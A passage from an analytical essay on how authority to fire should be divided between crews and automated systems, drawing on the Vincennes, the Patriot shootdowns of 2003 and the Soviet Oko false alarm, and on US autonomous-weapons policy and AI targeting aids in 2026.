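| Any "assumed enemy" track within 20 miles | Fires | Fires at other airliners leaving Iran |
| A military IFF reply on the track | Holds fire | Misses attackers that stay silent or send a civilian code |
| Fast, descending and heading for the ship | Holds fire | Misses an aircraft attacking from a height |
| Flying like an anti-ship missile | Holds fire | Ignores an aircraft until it launches something |

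Under the first rule, the standing order becomes an instruction to fire, so Aegis would have launched at 20 miles, the distance at which the crew had told their superior commander they would shoot. Rogers held fire at that point because the aircraft was not emitting fighter radar. Even with every number read correctly, the computer would therefore have destroyed the airliner about a minute sooner than he did.

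The second rule would have spared the airliner because the false Mode II reply never entered the main system's record of the track. The third would have spared it because it was climbing. Choosing either rule beforehand would have meant accepting that it would miss some attacks, even though both look obvious now. Crowe believed that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship.

Automatic engagement on the Vincennes would have moved the decision to fire from a captain under fire to whoever wrote the rule for firing. The rule's author would have been calmer and had more time, but could not have known that an airliner would take off late, during a gun battle, and fly towards the ship.

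#### Patriot without its crew

Removing the Patriot crew from the decision would probably not have saved the Tornado, because in automatic mode the computer could have fired as soon as the track met the conditions for engagement.

For the F/A-18, the answer depends on whose account is right. If Hawley is correct, the first available launcher fired without anyone intending it to, so there was hardly a human decision to remove. In semi-automatic mode, the order to bring launchers to ready would only have readied them, as the tactical director intended, and someone would then have had to authorise the shot. They might well have done so, with two batteries reporting a missile and seconds left.

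Removing people would have made more difference when crews held fire. According to Riggs's sources, one crew spared the other F/A-18, and the next day another refused to fire at fifteen supposed missiles. With automatic engagement and launchers at ready, the system could have fired at some of those tracks. We can't say how many, because it also had to classify a track as a threat to something it was defending. But considering only the two shootdowns understates how much the crews mattered.

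#### Oko with a direct line to action

The Oko alert could have triggered several actions. It apparently went up the chain of command automatically, and this harmed nobody. If it had also triggered the preliminary command, the Soviet Union would have removed a safeguard on its missiles and then had about ten minutes to notice that its radars showed nothing. Soviet leaders could have reversed that step, but they might not have if they were frightened.

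If the satellite warning system had been connected directly to a launch, the missiles would have left before the radars could contradict the satellites. Other nights would have been dangerous too, not only Petrov's shift. If the system gave a false alert on one night in every 1,000 (an invented figure), the chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%, and over ten years it would be about 97%. Requiring two fully independent satellites to agree might bring the rate down to one night in a million, but that would still leave a chance of about 0.4% per decade of starting a nuclear war by accident.

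### Four views of who should decide

#### Let the machine act where crews misread good data

The Vincennes is the natural example to cite for giving the machine more authority, and aviation offers some support. Kahn and colleagues explain that the computer on an Airbus enforces hard limits that stop pilots from stalling or overstressing the aircraft, and such aircraft have a very good safety record.

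But Aegis only took measurements, and accurate measurement doesn't guarantee good judgment. An automatic system following the first rule in the table would have applied a bad presumption to accurate data. The Airbus limits also concern quantities that the aircraft can measure, such as its own speed, and it cannot measure hostile intent.

#### Require a real human decision before firing

In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. It argues that people understand almost nothing about a situation in under three seconds, and that their understanding improves until about seven. These figures are based partly on a laboratory study of drivers. The crew that reportedly spared the second F/A-18 had a little time and a reason to check.

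The Vincennes case fits this view poorly, because Rogers made a real decision and had far more than five seconds. The proposal would also exempt "time-critical defensive systems", which would presumably include Patriot, even though the Patriot shootdowns are ARI's main historical evidence. ARI writes that with ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual control becomes meaningless. If so, five seconds cannot be enough, and ARI presents it only as a precondition for oversight, alongside training and better displays.

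#### Keep people for what cannot be undone

One view is that a computer may track, query and warn by itself, but a person must make any irreversible decision. This puts human attention where a mistake would do the most harm, and it doesn't depend on people being better judges than machines. The Oko case fits this view well, because Petrov could have corrected a mistaken report but nobody could have recalled a nuclear missile.

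A rule based on reversibility suits air defence badly, because holding fire can be irreversible too. If the track over Karbala had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew. Steps that look reversible can also make an irreversible one easier, as the order to bring launchers to ready apparently did. In principle an operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, but on 2 April nobody did in the seconds available.

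#### Count nominal control as automation

Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". American policy had long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined that term. In Hawley's experience, officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the console. Major General Vane described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. People who rarely control a system lose the skill to control it, and then have to take over at the hardest moment.

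The crews that held fire are the best evidence against taking this claim literally. They came from the same force and had the same poor training, yet they rejected what the computer showed them, so control can be useful even if it works only some of the time. Hawley also admits to no longer being sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work. Without a standard set in advance, every bad shot can count as proof of poor training, and nobody could test the claim.

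He thinks a high level of automation is right against a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because operators who interfere too much could be overwhelmed. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system, practise on difficult cases and take part in its development before the design is fixed. After 2003 the Army began teaching operators to question classifications, but when he wrote in 2017, it had not lengthened their training much.

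### A machine that can stop a shot but not start one

In all four views, authority is a single quantity to divide between people and machines. The two could instead have different powers. A person would have to order every shot, and the computer could only delay or block it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a crew wrongly orders a shot at 1 in 100 of the harmless aircraft it examines, and that the computer blocks nine in ten of those orders. If the two make their mistakes independently, wrong shots fall to 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the crew fires at 95% of real attackers and the computer wrongly blocks 2% of those shots. The crew then engages 0.95 × 0.98, or 93.1%, of attackers, so missed attacks rise from 5% to 6.9%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong shot is compared with a missed attack, as it does with a human override.

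#### Hard and soft blocks

Boeing traditionally gave its pilots soft limits, which warn them but let them override the warning. A weapon could have a soft limit or a hard one that the crew can't override. A soft limit seems better for a warship, because an enemy who learned the conditions for a hard limit could avoid attack by flying like an airliner. The soft limit would display the reason for blocking the shot, then allow it if the captain confirmed the order.

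Boeing's later history also shows why it is more dangerous to give a machine authority to start an action. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 Max that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it did not properly explain the change to them. Two crashes involving MCAS killed 346 people.

#### The test on each incident

On the Vincennes, a soft block could have displayed "target ascending, civilian code" after Rogers gave the order and asked him to confirm. At 385 knots, a ten-second pause would have let a real attacker come about 1.1 nautical miles closer, when it was already only some 11 miles away. The added danger would have been real but perhaps acceptable. But a pause is of little use unless it comes with a reason to doubt. In the actual incident, 17 seconds passed between the turning of the key and the launch, and nobody used them to check the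 altitude.

The Tornado shootdown is a harder case, because a computer that has classified a track as a missile would not block a shot at it. The errors in the calculation above are then far from independent. A compulsory pause followed by a fresh classification might have worked, since the British board thought the second classification would probably have been different. A ten-second pause would have fit within the British figure for the decision window, but not within Hawley's.

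In the F/A-18 case, the useful half of the rule is the ban on the machine starting an engagement. By Hawley's account, this ban would have prevented the accidental launch, and the crew would then have had to decide whether to fire at a track that looked entirely real.

That ban weakens the defense against real ballistic missiles. Crews might have been able to order each shot against nine missiles in 30 days, but not against dozens at once. Automatic fire could be allowed during a saturation attack, but a commander would have to declare the exception, preferably after a different kind of sensor had detected the launches. The number of tracks on Patriot's own radar cannot be the trigger, because the battery that saw fifteen missiles on its screen the next day was facing what looked exactly like a saturation attack.

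Under Soviet nuclear procedure, as Podvig describes it, the satellites could raise an alarm but could not start a launch. The drawback was that the first incoming missiles would land before the Soviet Union replied.

The Gettysburg case illustrates a weakness in letting a machine block a shot. The ship's IFF system was failing to mark friendly jets, so a block that relied on IFF would not have been triggered. The crew could have taken this as approval and been more confident in a wrong shot than they would have been without the safeguard. In the case of Flight 752, a lock that required a code from the coordination centre would have stopped the operator from firing, because he couldn't reach the centre, but it would also have stopped him from firing at a real cruise missile.

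Unequal authority therefore works well for a ship operating near airliners and even better for nuclear weapons, but it works poorly for an air-defense battery under heavy missile attack.

### The rules in late 2026

The main American rule, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to have performed reliably under realistic conditions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that officials often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that the policy does not contain.

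The directive distinguishes three levels of autonomy. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the targets. An operator-supervised weapon selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can intervene, and a fully autonomous weapon does so without that supervision. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating these definitions rather than replacing them. Patriot's automatic engagement is operator-supervised, but by Hawley's argument, a badly trained crew would make it fully autonomous without any change to the equipment.

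These rules may not last, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) gives the deadline as 90 days, which ran out in early September. Senator Ruben Gallego was worried that a rapid rewrite could compress testing or limit operators' judgement, and asked in a letter to the defence secretary how the Pentagon would reduce those risks (Gallego, 2026).

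#### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons into the annual defence bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that weapons would need a way for operators to intervene and a record of how the system selected its targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill still does not define appropriate human judgement.

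The most useful proposal for the questions these incidents raise may be a repository of failures and near misses, which would record some cases where crews doubted a wrong classification and held fire. The bill also gives more work to DOT&E, the testing office whose requests about Patriot were still open in 2017. According to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

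The bill is not law. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog, reports that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, but a vote to bring the Senate version to the floor failed. By 18 September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a joint text. Liang writes that the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

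#### Nuclear launch

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement and not a treaty. The Senate bill would go further by making it illegal under American law to use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

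A ban on letting computers make the launch decision would not cover Petrov's job, which was to assess a warning. A government could let a computer make that assessment, have a president act on it, and still comply with the ban. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration came closer to covering Petrov's job by promising a human role in the actions that inform the president's decision as well as those that carry it out.

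#### Certification before purchase

ARI also wants AI systems to pass certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. The developer would have to supply a "model card" listing the training data and its gaps, known failures, and uses the system is unsuitable for.

Such a card could have helped Patriot crews, who did not know about the misclassifications in the Army's own tests. But there may be no finished system to test before a contract is signed, and several of Patriot's faults became apparent only in exercises or in Kuwait, where many radars were working close together. Someone would have to update the card for every software version and every new theatre, and make sure that the crews read it.

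### AI decision aids now in use

Much military AI does not fire weapons. According to ARI, American forces in the 2026 war with Iran used Anthropic's Claude, a language model, within the Maven Smart System, which helps analysts find targets. People still decide what to strike. ARI mentions targeting errors in the same operations, but does not show that the software caused them.

The closest parallel is Patriot, where people approved a conclusion they had little time or information to question. A second is the Tornado, where the classification criteria did not suit the theatre. ARI gives a similar example from Maven, whose image-recognition software was trained mainly on images from the Middle East and was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added satellite pictures of the country.

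Aegis and Patriot follow rules that engineers wrote, so an engineer can in principle trace why a track met them. A machine-learning system derives its own rules from examples, and often nobody can say why it reached a particular answer. ARI perhaps overstates this contrast, since the public still has no agreed explanation for the false track over Karbala more than twenty years later. But in the Tornado case, the RAF board could at least identify the criteria as too broad and ask for narrower ones, whereas a learned model may have no list of criteria to correct.

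Analysts using the newer systems often have more time to decide than a Patriot crew did. A building on a target list usually poses no immediate threat to them, so taking an hour to check it usually does far less harm than the same delay would have done to a Patriot crew. The case for letting a computer act alone is therefore weaker. If analysts have only seconds for each target, that is usually because commanders want more strikes per day, and commanders can change that.

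The incidents are evidence of how a check can fail, for instance when the person checking sees only the computer's conclusion or when a second source shares the first one's mistake. They provide no error rate for Claude or Maven, and they can't show whether analysts make better decisions with those systems than without them.

The directive may not cover these tools. It excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a program that only recommends targets could fall under that exclusion, even if its users approve nearly all of them.
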